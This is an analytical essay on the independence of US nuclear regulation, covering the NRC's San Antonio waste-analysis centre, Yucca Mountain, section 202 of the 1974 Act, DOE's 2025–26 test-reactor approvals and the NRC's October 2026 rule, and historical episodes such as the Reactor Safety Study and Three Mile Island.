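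This independence was expensive. In 2007 the NRC renewed the contract for five years at $123 million, or almost $25 million a year (SwRI, 2007). The five-year total was about a third of the $365 million that all the NRC's agreements with DOE laboratories were worth in July 2009, and it paid for expertise in a much narrower range of subjects.

The charter also limited how far the centre could help with other conflicts. The NRC moved a review of spent fuel there after finding that the DOE laboratory it had in mind would have a significant conflict. But when the staff looked for alternatives in 28 areas in 1998, they named only two where an expanded centre could help, and neither was among the four with no other source. For some work outside the charter, the NRC relied on an exception in federal purchasing rules meant to preserve essential industrial and research capacity, but the staff warned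 that they could not count on it. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, wanted the staff to be ready to expand the centre if DOE took ownership of the spent fuel stored at reactor sites.

The centre was independent of the applicant but relied on a contract from a single sponsor, the NRC, so its scientists had reason to avoid embarrassing the agency. They also had an interest in the repository programme continuing, since their work depended on it. Those pressures are less troubling than having the applicant's contractors review the application.

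### Sandia's change of role

Events at Sandia National Laboratories showed why the NRC had wanted an exclusive arrangement. Sandia had long been one of the NRC's main contractors. It had developed the MELCOR accident code and, in a report published in 2000, estimated the risk of moving spent fuel by road and rail. In 2005 the NRC hired it for further work on spent fuel transport. Luis Reyes, then the NRC's executive director for operations, told the chairman in *Chairman Review of an Acquisition for Spent Fuel Transport Risk Assessment* (2006) that the staff planned to expand the agreement from about $254,000 to $1.23 million.

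The study's main purpose was to support the NRC's reviews of transport to Yucca Mountain and to storage sites away from reactors. By the time Reyes wrote, the staff knew that Sandia might take on a new role for DOE's waste office. DOE later made Sandia the lead laboratory for the repository's scientific work. A laboratory that the NRC was paying to assess the risks of waste shipments became a leading contributor to the repository application, which depended on those shipments.

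Even without the new role, Sandia would have been revising its own earlier estimates, a situation close to the directive's example of a laboratory reviewing its own code. The staff saw that history as an advantage. They cited Sandia's previous study, its development of the main computer code for transport risk and its reputation in testing shipping containers, and said that no other organisation was better qualified. The NRC had created the research centre in San Antonio as an independent source of advice on nuclear waste, including transport. But the centre had not built the code, and the staff preferred Sandia, a DOE laboratory, for this important part of the subject.

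As precautions, a different organisation would carry out a peer review under a separate contract, and the public could comment on the draft. Sandia would have to disclose similar work for DOE and others before and during the project, and the NRC would then decide whether to avoid the conflict or waive it. Reyes said the staff would consider Sandia's expected role for DOE and follow the conflict rules, but he did not say how they would resolve the matter. The assessment covered general types of container and shipment, so the conflict was less direct than if Sandia had been reviewing the repository itself.

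The NRC's instructions to Sandia were another possible source of bias. One stated objective was to "enhance public acceptance of spent fuel transportation risk estimates". NRC staff hoped the updated analysis would help ease public concern, and they expected it to confirm that the risks were low, as earlier studies had found. A researcher could reasonably infer which result the NRC would prefer. Conflict-of-interest rules cover a contractor's other clients and interests, so they would not reveal pressure from the regulator.

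### The Yucca Mountain review

DOE submitted its application on 3 June 2008. The centre's contract covered technical help with the NRC's review, for which its staff had spent two decades preparing. They had helped develop the criteria and methods the NRC would use to judge DOE's studies of the site.

The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in March 2010, before the review was complete, and Congress stopped funding the project after that fiscal year. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to continue the review with the money it had left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2018). NRC staff finished their safety report in January 2015. They concluded that the repository would meet the NRC's standards once DOE took certain further steps, such as acquiring land and water rights, and advised against authorising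 construction until then.

This outcome is limited evidence about whether the centre made the review more independent. The staff largely agreed with DOE on safety, which could mean DOE's science was sound or the reviewers were too accommodating. The licensing hearings, in which Nevada and other opponents had raised as many as 300 issues, would have been the best test, but they stalled for lack of money. The NRC's chairman told Congress in 2015 that finishing the licensing process would cost another $330 million. Still, the arrangement let the NRC get technical advice on DOE's application from an organisation that was not also helping DOE prepare it.

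### The centre after Yucca Mountain

The centre's income fell as the repository stalled. SwRI (2012) announced a five-year renewal worth almost $76 million, and SwRI (2018) another worth up to $52 million. The NRC renewed the contract for the seventh time on 29 March 2023, without full competition (NRC, *Operation of the Center for Nuclear Waste Analyses*, 2023). The only available value for that contract comes from a commercial tracking service, Federal Compass' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Award*.

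| Renewal | Value | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $123 million | 5 years | $24.6 million |
| 2012 | Almost $76 million | 5 years | About $15 million |
| 2018 | Up to $52 million | Up to 5 years | Up to $10.4 million |
| 2023 | $10.6 million (tracker's ceiling) | 3 years | About $3.5 million |

The last row is the least certain, because Federal Compass may be counting only part of what the NRC could spend. It also lists a companion contract with a ceiling of $4.3 million, covering the centre's work for other customers, but the two contracts together total less than $15 million. The official announcements alone show that the maximum annual value fell by more than half between 2007 and 2018, before adjusting for inflation.

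As the repository work shrank, the centre took on other subjects. By 2007 it was advising the NRC on interim waste storage, fuel factories and some reactor projects. It later helped the NRC prepare an environmental impact statement for a private company's proposed spent fuel store in New Mexico. In September 2026, SwRI's web page *Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses (CNWRA)* listed nuclear power generation, transport, environmental assessment and the decommissioning of old facilities among the centre's fields. According to the same page, the centre remains the only FFRDC that the NRC sponsors.

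The centre no longer works only for the NRC. In 2007 SwRI was describing projects for foreign governments and agencies, and the NRC's 2018 contract justification allowed for services to other federal agencies. SwRI now also offers the centre's "unbiased evaluations" to state and local governments and commercial entities. Outside work probably helps keep specialists employed when the NRC has less for them to do. But a commercial client that holds or wants an NRC licence could create the same kind of conflict that the centre was founded to avoid, so the disclosure rules matter more now than they did in 1987.

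Before each renewal of an FFRDC's contract, federal purchasing rules require the sponsor to review thoroughly whether it still needs the organisation. The NRC's inspector general audited the centre's contract in 2023 and made two recommendations, which concerned final invoices and the closing of old contracts. Those problems are minor compared with deciding how much independent expertise the NRC should maintain while no repository is under active review.

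The centre's funding after early 2026 is unclear. In January, Federal Compass listed about $7 million committed under the main contract, with a completion date of 28 March 2026. In June it listed $4.2 million committed under the companion contract, which was due to run until March 2027. The tracker's dates may be unreliable, since it also gives the companion contract an expected duration of 46 years, and they do not show whether the NRC extended the main contract.

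The country still has no permanent repository. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) reports that Yucca Mountain remains stalled and that spent fuel sits at 80 sites. The Trump administration has signed memoranda with five states to explore alternatives, including shared interim storage and reprocessing, which recovers usable material from spent fuel. If DOE applies for a licence to build any of these facilities, the NRC will again need reviewers who do not work for DOE. The centre the NRC founded to provide them has far less money than it had in 2007.

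## Who judges reactors that the promoting agency sponsors

DOE has never needed an NRC licence for most of its reactors, though it did need one for the repository at Yucca Mountain. In 1974 Congress made the licence requirement depend largely on what a reactor was for. Since 2025 DOE has approved private companies' test reactors on its own authority. In October 2026 the NRC issued a rule on how companies can use those approvals when they apply to build commercial plants.

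### What section 202 covers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 exempted facilities that contractors built or ran for the AEC. ERDA inherited the exemption, so a government research reactor at Oak Ridge or in Idaho could run without an NRC licence. In section 202 of the 1974 Act, Congress made four exceptions. ERDA would need a licence for:

- demonstration breeder reactors cooled by liquid metal;
- other demonstration reactors, unless they already existed;
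- facilities used mainly to store high-level waste from licensed plants;
- long-term stores for ERDA's own high-level waste, unless they were part of research.

The NRC regulated a demonstration reactor if it supplied power to a utility's system or if ERDA ran it in any other way "for the purpose of demonstrating the suitability for commercial application" of the design. Two reactors of the same type could therefore have different regulators. ERDA judged the safety of the Fast Flux Test Facility because that reactor only tested fuel for breeders. A breeder meant to show utilities that the design worked would need an NRC licence.

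There was good reason to treat demonstration reactors differently, because a working one is the promoting agency's best argument for a design. If that agency also certified the reactor as safe, the NRC would later receive applications for copies of a plant the government had already approved.

ERDA kept responsibility for everything else, including naval reactors, weapons plants and research reactors. The Shippingport power station stayed outside the NRC's authority because it was already running. Two large research reactors, the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge and the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, have never had an NRC licence, according to *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (2025), by Ponangi and Lutz of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new nuclear energy. DOE authorises each of its reactors individually under its own rules,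 which cover safety analysis, operating limits and quality assurance. DOE therefore both sponsors the research at these reactors and decides whether they are safe enough, as the AEC did.

A weakness of Section 202 is that it depends on a reactor's purpose, which the sponsoring agency usually describes.

### The Clinch River breeder

The Clinch River breeder, a plant of about 350 megawatts planned near Oak Ridge, was clearly intended as the next step in the breeder programme that Shaw had championed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, would run it and use its electricity. Under the AEC, the commissioners who wanted the breeder would also have licensed it. After the breakup, its sponsors had to apply to the NRC, which they did in 1975.

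President Carter tried to cancel the plant in 1977 because he feared that breeders would spread plutonium usable in bombs, and the licensing review stopped. The Reagan administration revived the project in 1981. DOE then asked the NRC to let it start preparing the site before the usual hearings finished. The commissioners refused in March 1982 but agreed that August, after DOE asked again. NRC staff completed a favourable safety review in 1983. In October the Senate refused to keep paying for the plant, whose estimated cost had risen several times over, and the project ended without a construction permit.

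Money and politics stopped Clinch River, so the NRC never had to decide whether to license the government's most important civilian reactor. DOE still had to justify its plans to an agency it did not control, which turned it down at least once. But the commissioners changed their minds within five months, which suggests that a separate regulator could still feel pressure to keep a favoured project moving.

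### The 1997 pilot

Section 202 left most DOE sites outside the NRC's authority, though Clinch River was an exception. By the 1990s, contamination at the weapons plants had damaged trust in DOE's ability to regulate itself, and the department's leaders considered accepting an outside regulator. In 1997 DOE and the NRC signed a memorandum of understanding to study the legal and regulatory problems of moving some facilities to NRC oversight. This pilot programme led the NRC to search in 1998 for alternatives to DOE's laboratories.

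NRC staff examined three sites as if the NRC were going to regulate them: Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge, and a storage basin for spent fuel at Savannah River in South Carolina. They concluded that the NRC could regulate such sites without requiring major changes. DOE decided that the benefits did not justify the cost and disruption. In 1999 Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, declined to pursue the change, and the pilot ended. Congress did not pass the legislation that a general transfer would have required.

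Both agencies had an interest in the answer, because the NRC stood to gain authority and DOE to lose it. The pilot covered only three sites, so it could not show what regulating the whole weapons complex would have cost. But DOE's opposition ended the effort, so the promoting agency had a large influence on whether anyone else would regulate it.

### DOE starts approving private test reactors

The 1997 pilot would have let the NRC judge DOE's facilities. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to rely more on DOE's judgments about other people's reactors. It called for a faster way to approve designs that DOE or the Defense Department had tested and shown to work safely. The NRC was to consider only the new risks from commercial use, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed" by the two departments.

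A companion order, 14301, directed DOE to approve at least three advanced reactors, with the goal of bringing each to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program, and Ponangi and Lutz call the pace and scale unprecedented for the department. DOE announced that Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first to reach criticality, at Idaho National Laboratory. Deployable Energy's Unity was the third and met the order's goal, according to DOE (2026).

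Patel (2026) reports in *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* that Aalo Atomics' test reactor in Idaho was the fourth to reach criticality by 4 July. Four is the latest available count. Being chosen for the programme did not by itself permit a company to run a reactor, so DOE must have authorised at least those four to start.

None of these four was a working power plant, either. The Mark-0 and Aalo-X tests both ran at zero power, meaning the operators kept the chain reaction so weak that the core gave off almost no heat. Such a test can check whether engineers have correctly calculated how neutrons behave in the core, but it provides very little evidence about whether the cooling system would work after an accident, because there is hardly any decay heat to remove.

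### Whether the approvals are legal

DOE's authority comes from the exemption it inherited through ERDA. The law requires any "person" who runs a reactor to have an NRC licence, but its definition of "person" excludes DOE and its contractors. According to Ponangi and Lutz, the prevailing interpretation is that DOE can therefore authorise reactors that it or its contractors operate for research. In the pilot programme, DOE applies this interpretation to reactors that companies have designed and hope to sell.

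Some of these projects are far from any national laboratory. Valar Atomics has a test reactor at a state-owned energy centre in Orangeville, Utah, and Deep Fission planned to run one at the bottom of a mile-deep borehole in Parsons, Kansas. Both examples come from comments to the NRC by Beyond Nuclear (2026) and 12 other groups opposed to the new policy. These groups argue that the pilot breaks section 202, and they quote DOE's website, which describes the pilot as a route for "advanced reactor demonstration to fast-track commercial licensing".

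A private reactor that is not run for DOE needs an ordinary licence, so DOE would undermine its case for the exemption if it argued that section 202 covers only government facilities and that the pilot reactors belong to companies. If a reactor counts as DOE's, section 202 applies whenever its purpose is to demonstrate that the design is suitable for commercial use. DOE's better argument is that the pilot reactors are for research, which is plausible for a zero-power physics test but much less plausible once a company runs a reactor at full power to show customers what they would be buying. An executive order cannot by itself repeal section 202, which allows exceptions only where the Atomic Energy Act or another law provides them.

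The groups also point out that earlier reactors with DOE funding went through the NRC. TerraPower got a construction permit for its sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming in March 2026, but it is a private company building a power station and would have needed a licence whoever helped to pay for it. Kairos Power's Hermes is a closer comparison because it is a prototype that will not generate electricity. DOE is supporting it with $303 million, and Kairos still needed a construction permit from the NRC, which it got in 2023.

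The older route, in which the NRC judges the safety of reactors that DOE helps fund, remains open. In October 2026 NRC staff finished their review of Long Mott, a partly DOE-funded project in Texas with four gas-cooled reactors. They concluded in the *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) that there was reasonable assurance that the final design would have an adequate safety margin, and they recommended that the commissioners make the safety findings needed for a construction permit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) separately reviewed the novel features.

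### The rule of 22 October 2026

The NRC already had a standard for new types of reactor. An applicant had to use analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination of these to show that each safety feature would work. It also had to show that the features would work together, and it needed enough data to check its computer models for normal operation and specified accidents. Alternatively, it could test a prototype plant across a similar range of conditions.

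In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a third option. An applicant could include "consideration of relevant information" from a design that DOE or the Defense Department had authorised and tested, provided it explained how "attributes of the authorization" met the NRC's regulations. The law firm Orrick, in *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026), interpreted this as an alternative to the analysis and testing the NRC already required. The proposal's wording supported that interpretation, because "or" joined the new option to the old ones.

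The NRC was more careful in the final rule. It moved the option to a separate paragraph and said that applicants who use it must show how the earlier authorisation satisfies the NRC's regulations, including the existing standard for safety features. A DOE authorisation can now help an applicant meet that standard but does not replace it.

| | Proposal, April 2026 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
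| Place in the regulations for conventional licences | A third option in section 50.43(e) | A new section 50.43(f) |
| Role of the earlier authorisation | An alternative to the existing options for proving safety features | A way to meet the existing standard in 50.43(e) |
| The NRC's account of Order 14300 | Reviews "shall focus solely" on new risks | Reviews "should focus solely" on new risks |

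An applicant may cite analyses, test data and other information from DOE or military demonstration programmes, but must still meet every NRC requirement for a commercial plant. It must identify changes in the design, the way the reactor functions, the site, the hazards and the assumptions behind the earlier safety review, and show that the plant meets those requirements with the changes. A parallel provision for the NRC's new licensing system for advanced reactors requires applicants to consider how the plant's features affect one another and the conditions those features will face over the plant's lifetime.

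Suppose a company tests a small reactor in the Idaho desert and then wants to build a larger version near a city. It could submit the fuel temperatures measured in Idaho, but its application would also have to address the larger core's greater decay heat, the chance that the new site might flood, and the many more people who might have to evacuate after an accident. The rule therefore saves the most work when the commercial plant closely resembles the test reactor, and much less when the test reactor was small and ran at very low power.

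The NRC followed the rule with guidance on 23 November. The guidance is voluntary and directs applicants to some, but not all, of the NRC's requirements, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026). How much an applicant can reuse from DOE's earlier authorization will therefore depend heavily on what NRC reviewers accept in the first few cases.

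### What the commenters wanted

The NRC received 136 unique comment submissions on the proposal. Its news release, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), names two changes it made in response. The final rule now states that applicants remain responsible for meeting all legal requirements, and it gives examples of information they can use.

Beyond Nuclear and its allies wanted the NRC to withdraw the rule. They objected that the proposal relied on tests showing a design could "function safely" but did not define the phrase. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the courts have held that the NRC cannot weigh costs when deciding what protection is adequate. DOE might have accepted a risk in a short experiment that would be unacceptable in a plant running for decades. The groups also said the NRC was handing its own job to applicants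 by asking them to explain why DOE's approval satisfied NRC rules.

That last complaint is the weakest of the three. The conferees in 1974 wanted applicants to carry the burden of proof, and a company that wants credit for a DOE test should have to explain why the test is relevant. The concern about the word "safely" was more serious, and the final rule largely deals with it by keeping the existing standard in force. The rule does not deal with the underlying fear that NRC staff would accept DOE's conclusions without checking them.

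Supporters of faster licensing had a similar concern. In *Public Comment on NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized* (2026), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance welcomed the proposal but asked the NRC to say explicitly that a DOE authorisation "may inform, but does not substitute for" its own safety decision. The Alliance noted that DOE's pilot reviews might not fully cover decommissioning, the plant's whole life cycle or environmental review, and asked for guidance on how NRC reviewers should handle these gaps.

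The Alliance also wanted to limit the ACRS to advising on whether the NRC was right to rely on DOE's work, without reopening DOE's technical conclusions. This would avoid duplication, but it is hard to judge whether the NRC was right to rely on those conclusions without reviewing them. If a DOE calculation leaves out an important type of pipe break, the committee can discover that only by examining the calculation.

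In *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, Stenger, Forbes and Tosini-Corea of the law firm Hogan Lovells, which advises reactor developers, also suggested that companies use the comment period to help shape the limits of "acceptable reliance" on DOE's work.

### Test data and safety judgments

The NRC (2026) announced the proposal in April under a headline about streamlining reviews with "DOE/DOW Data". Regulators have reused data before. The AEC's limit on cladding damage, for example, relied on measurements from Oak Ridge, but the regulators decided what those measurements meant for a licence.

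Order 14300 instead relies on DOE's conclusion about safety, that a risk has "already been addressed." To reach that conclusion, someone at DOE has to decide which accidents to consider, how likely they are, and how much margin is enough. An NRC engineer can check a temperature reading by asking how the laboratory calibrated the instrument or by comparing the reading with another test. But to check DOE's conclusion that the temperature was low enough, the engineer has to redo at least part of the safety review, which the order was meant to avoid.

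The rule also allows applicants to cite analyses, which are harder to classify. NRC staff can rerun a DOE calculation, but its result depends on assumptions such as how quickly a valve closes or how much fuel fails. Someone chose those assumptions for a particular reactor and purpose, and the NRC accepts them too if it accepts the calculation as a whole.

In April the NRC said it expected that it "would not need to repeat technical reviews" by the two departments where those reviews covered the same subjects as its own, which goes beyond reusing data. By October it was describing the rule as a way to build on existing evidence while "independently evaluating" commercial projects. The two statements are compatible if NRC staff examine DOE's review closely enough to know why they agree with it, but not if they skip a subject because DOE has already approved it.

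An October 2025 addendum to an agreement between the NRC and DOE could help with this or make it worse. It lets the NRC observe DOE's safety reviews and see the technical information behind them. In *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*, Camacho (2025) described the arrangement as the NRC deferring to DOE, and reported warnings from scientists and former regulators that the NRC's plans could endanger public health. Guidance the NRC released in January 2026 lets its staff ask questions and submit comments during DOE's and the military's reviews, as Camacho (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*.

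An NRC engineer who has watched DOE's review will understand its assumptions much better than one who reads about them two years later, and can ask for a missing measurement while the test reactor is still available. But DOE makes the decision, so it could run the test without answering the NRC's comments. The engineer may also find it awkward to reject an analysis that the NRC had a chance to criticise. The safest arrangement would be for the NRC to record its disagreements at the time and have different staff review the commercial application.

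### The dispute over independence

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the agency can support faster licensing without giving up its safety mission. "Independence does not mean isolation," he told an energy conference in June 2026 (Acharya, 2026). He said the NRC should not cut itself off from the country's needs and pointed to growing demand for electricity.

There is a reasonable case for this. Congress meant the NRC to work with other agencies, and section 205 requires them to share information with it. If DOE has already paid for a good experiment, making a company repeat it costs money and delays the plant without making anyone safer. NRC staff could spend the time they save on the parts of a design that nobody has tested. The NRC expects applicants and its reviewers to save money, although in April it could not give a useful estimate of how much.

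The critics believe that the administration is undoing the 1974 separation. In its comments, Beyond Nuclear cites a report that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, told the NRC's leaders that they would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors that DOE or the military had approved. The NRC has publicly rejected that idea, and the Alliance quotes it as saying that "no other federal agency is going to tell NRC what decision to make". The final rule supports the NRC's account, since it does not require the agency to accept DOE's findings.

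But the NRC's freedom to reject those findings also depends on its commissioners' job security. Section 201(e) of the 1974 Act allows the president to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In June 2025, three weeks after signing Order 14300, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, who said the president had given no cause. Ponangi and Lutz quote a broader guarantee from section 201, that no other official or agency may direct the commission, but the section as Congress passed it does not contain that sentence. The limit on removals was therefore one of the commissioners' main legal protections.

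The White House also gained a say in the NRC's rules in February 2025, when an executive order extended its review of major regulations to independent agencies. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, classed the April proposal as significant, and the NRC submitted it for review. There is no evidence that the reviewers weakened it, and the version the NRC adopted in October was stricter than the proposal. Still, the president who had set DOE a deadline for getting reactors running could also review the terms on which the NRC would use DOE's results.

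Some people who want more reactors think this could backfire. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) at the Energy Innovation Reform Project, which promotes energy technology, counts more than 25 NRC rulemakings under way because of Order 14300. They argue for narrow changes, because a sweeping reorganisation can slow an agency down while its staff and applicants learn the new system. They also warn that if the public stops trusting the NRC's independence, political fights could stall projects and drive investors away. A company that saves a few months by relying on DOE's judgment could lose them if opponents persuade a court that the NRC never made its own.

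## Whether separation made the regulator independent

The 2025–26 dispute over DOE's test reactors turns on whether the NRC is still independent, but people use that word for three different things.

A regulator is independent of the promoting agency if that agency cannot stop it from investigating a safety question or overrule its answer. The AEC's regulatory staff lacked this independence because Shaw controlled the experiments and the commissioners wanted reactors built. A regulator is independent of industry if companies cannot get a justified requirement dropped because they dislike its cost. Its technical judgment is independent if its staff and contractors report what they find, even when the regulator's leaders would prefer another answer. In 1974 Congress legislated mainly for independence from the promoting agency, which a regulator can have without the other two kinds.

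| Independence | Sign that it is missing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the promoting agency | DOE blocks or shapes a safety decision | Licensing of DOE projects, access to laboratories and test fuel |
| From industry | The NRC tolerates known faults or drops justified requirements | Inspections, fines, investigations by Congress |
| Of technical judgment | Researchers soften a finding, or nobody looks for it | The Reactor Safety Study, Three Mile Island, researchers' own accounts |

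The Act clearly made the regulator more independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power. Walker and Wellock point out that the NRC, unlike the AEC's regulatory staff, had the final say on safety questions, so development priorities were less likely to override its judgment. DOE had to apply to the NRC for a licence for the Clinch River breeder. The evidence is more mixed on whether the NRC was independent of industry and whether its technical judgment was independent.

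### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's judgment soon came under scrutiny because of a study it had inherited. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of a severe reactor accident. The AEC, which also promoted reactors, paid for the study, and its staff helped him. The NRC published the final version in October 1975.

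Rasmussen's team listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They then worked backwards from each system's failure to the faulty valves, pumps or human errors that could cause it, a method called fault-tree analysis. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gave the likelihood of that accident. For example, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling failed once in 100 attempts, the two would coincide about once in 100,000 years.

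Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures is valid only if the failures are unconnected. In March 1975 a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cable insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems that were supposed to back each other up.

The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or roughly one meltdown every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. It found that most meltdowns would be expected to kill few people or none. Its executive summary estimated that 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, and compared this risk to the risk from meteorites.

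Critics inside and outside the NRC objected that the study had missed many paths to an accident and that its data did not support the comparisons in its executive summary. The NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which reported in September 1978. The group endorsed the method and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found that the summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

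The NRC had let a misleading summary stand for more than three years, but it also commissioned the review and accepted its embarrassing findings, whereas the AEC had tried to keep the Semiscale results quiet.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and coolant escaped from the reactor. The control panel did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

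In its October 1979 report, President Carter's commission under John Kemeny criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. It also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top", in a passage quoted by Longstreth and colleagues. This is the most direct evidence that the 1974 split left old attitudes in place. But some of the regulatory staff who moved from the AEC had fought Shaw to get safety research done, so having worked at the AEC only partly explains those attitudes.

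The NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to run a second inquiry. His report of January 1980 concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not manage a national safety programme for operating plants. Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter instead kept the commission and gave its chairman more authority. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the NRC and DOE both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

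The failure to learn from other plants was especially damaging. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer and an NRC inspector both raised concerns, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Walker and Wellock write that nobody had absorbed or passed on information about such malfunctions. After the accident, the NRC created an office to review operating data.

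The NRC's research had also concentrated on a different kind of accident from the one at Three Mile Island. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to a 1986 review, shows that the NRC's first research programme dealt mainly with breaks in large pipes. LOFT, the Idaho test reactor, was its most expensive project over the next decade. Three Mile Island began with a small leak that human error made much worse. The Reactor Safety Study had given considerable weight to small leaks and operator errors, and Longstreth and colleagues cite later analysis that credits it with identifying the type of risk behind the accident. The NRC had published this useful warning in the study, but afterwards it argued mostly about the study's summary.

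Kemeny's commission recommended research on small leaks, multiple failures, human error and the consequences of a meltdown. The NRC then expanded its research on damaged fuel, the escape of radioactive material and the hydrogen that overheated cladding produces.

Neither ERDA nor DOE appears to have prevented the NRC from studying small leaks between 1975 and 1979, and the NRC had its own growing research budget. Three Mile Island is therefore weak evidence that the promoting agency still controlled the regulator. It is better evidence that the NRC took over the AEC's research questions along with its research managers and was slow to ask new ones.

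### Too lenient or too cautious

The NRC became stricter after the accident. It tightened operator training and licensing, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Yet in a 1987 report, *NRC Coziness with Industry*, a House subcommittee charged that the NRC had failed to keep the industry at arm's length and, in some critical areas, had given up its role as regulator.

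The subcommittee argued from individual cases, which could show that NRC officials had been too accommodating in particular disputes, but not how often that happened. The number of fines is no better a measure of independence, because it can rise when inspectors become stricter or when plants get worse. Congress's audit office was more specific in 1997, when it faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants and failing to make their owners correct safety problems.

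Plant operators made the opposite complaint. In a 1981 survey they said the stream of new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. In 1994 several utilities hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the NRC. It concluded that the rules themselves ensured safety but inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41 per cent of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. The utilities had an interest in that result, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors and their supervisors lacked a clear idea of how to concentrate on the most important safety issues.

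Delays are harder to attribute to the regulator's caution. Unit 1 of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania got its operating licence six years after its construction permit, while Unit 2 took 13 years. Safety rules changed during those years, but electricity demand also grew more slowly and financing became more difficult. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC resumed full-power licensing in August 1980 and licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years.

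In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its regulation more on measured risk. The agency was already working on this, and in 2000 it introduced an oversight system in which its response to each problem depends on how much the problem affects safety. The industry praised the change, as did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that had challenged the AEC's emergency cooling rules. The NRC had given way to political pressure that suited the industry, but in this case the result was probably better regulation.

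The complaints that the NRC was too lenient and that it was too cautious can both be accurate. An inspector who spends the week on minor paperwork may miss a serious decline in maintenance. Longstreth and colleagues write that the NRC appeared to Congress "both captured and capricious".

Congress has since moved the NRC's official purpose closer to promotion. In 2001 the NRC told Congress that it "does not have a promotional role". The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to adopt a new mission statement under which it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In the statement it adopted in January 2025, the NRC says it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

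### Fifty years of research money

The NRC's research budget quadrupled in its first six years and then halved in the next five. The table converts the totals to 1985 dollars. The figures for 1975 and 1981 use the inflation adjustment that the National Academies applied to the electricity industry's research budget. The last row assumes that prices have risen to between two and a half and three times their 1985 level.

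| Fiscal year | Research budget at the time | In 1985 dollars, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | $98 million |
| 1981 | $209 million | $255 million |
| 1986 | $108 million | $106 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $54.7 million | $20 million |

By this measure, the 2027 request is worth about a fifth of the 1975 budget and less than a tenth of the 1981 peak. The fall in money for experiments is steeper, because the 2027 figure includes salaries while the earlier totals cover only research contracts. Research took almost a third of the NRC's budget in 1986, and in 2027 it would take about 6 per cent of the $892.3 million total that the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* reports.

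Research staffing has fallen much less than research funding. The research director had more than 200 professionals in 1986, some of them working on standards, and the 2027 budget request would pay for 141 posts. The NRC has therefore kept more of its ability to interpret research than of its ability to fund it.

Much of the early decline came from the end of LOFT. Idaho's laboratory received about 39 per cent of NRC research contracts in 1981 and less than 18 per cent in 1986, so its funding fell from roughly $82 million to $19 million. That accounts for about three-fifths of the total cut. A regulator does not need to replace every experiment that has served its purpose, but the NRC also cancelled all its research on advanced reactors and reduced its work on waste, earth science and the health effects of radiation. Research on risk assessment, the method Rasmussen had developed, doubled.

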